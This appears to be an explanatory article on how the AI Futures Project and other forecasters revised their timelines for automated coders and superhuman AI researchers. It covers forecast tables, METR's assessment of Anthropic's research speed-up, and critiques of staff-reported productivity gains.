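In the simplest version, the forecaster assumes that the gain from AI keeps doubling. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

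All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Their final forecasts, which assume nobody deliberately slows AI development, still differed by more than two years:

| August 2026 forecast of an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
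|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### From coding to research judgment

The model's second stage begins with the automated coder and ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research judgment matches that of the best human researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good the agents' judgment is at the start, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are limited.

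Decomposition mainly shortens the first stage. If it brings the automated coder forward, the second stage starts with agents whose judgment has had less time to improve. Suppose their judgment needs another 40 months of progress at the present pace, and an automated coder speeds up progress by 50%. If the coder arrives after 29 months, the remaining 11 months of progress take about 7, so the superhuman researcher arrives after about 36 months. If decomposition brings the coder forward by 17 months, to month 12, the remaining 28 months of progress take about 19, and the researcher arrives after about 31 months, less than six months sooner.

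Evidence conflicts on how soon AI systems will have good judgment. Greenblatt wrote in his Redwood Research post that judgment was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. He suggested that it depends mostly on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. In August, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research judgment. But those tasks had verifiable answers, and METR's tests suggest that AI judgment is weakest where answers are hard to verify.

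### The November forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the project's forecasts more than any other evidence. In December 2025, the project pushed back its date for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because it expected less acceleration from partial automation. By August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which is the speedup the project now derives from METR's report.

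In their update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update compares several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
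| Extending the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The project warns that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. It published the update quickly and says the modelling may contain errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Its explanations of why the earlier model was wrong are "highly preliminary". Much of the evidence comes from one company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

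The new forecasts depend less on the argument about splitting up projects than the original model did. Most of the methods extend a measured speed-up or level of automation, so they don't require deciding which time horizon is long enough. If Anthropic's researchers already benefit from giving agents small pieces of large projects, the measured speed-up includes that benefit. But extending the trend assumes that the remaining work, which includes most of the research judgment, will be about as easy to automate as the work already automated.

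### What moved other forecasters

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions. In April, Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a forecaster's median time until it arrives, if the original median is only a few years away. The AI Futures Project has used different definitions of a superhuman AI researcher. In December 2025, it meant a system that makes all human researchers obsolete, which is close to full automation. In November 2026, it meant roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI, which is closer to AI research parity.

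In spring 2026, Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%, and called his guesses unstable. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 had all exceeded his expectations. He had also seen agents do months of work on easy-to-check software, where horizons already seemed to be growing faster than exponentially. He took this as a real example of later doublings becoming easier, but expected companies that automated only such work to run into other limits quickly.

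Cotra's median earlier in the year was early 2030. She had already concluded from Opus 4.6 that her January forecasts for software were too cautious, and she then concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was dramatically speeding up research. In November, she wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. That result depends on this feedback continuing, whether or not agents can split up long projects.

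Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agreed that people should move their forecasts to earlier dates, but thought many should have done so months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace.

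Karthik Tadepalli had written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but two weeks after the AI Futures Project's update he thought people were overreacting. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra compute for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

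Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, which reached 12-fold in October. He calculates that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same method, that answer implies AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast.

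The two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's question measures the gain from models newer than GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding agent, while the acceleration at Anthropic is relative to a period when AI contributed much less. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be slightly higher than the survey implies. Parity would require a far more extreme answer, that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.
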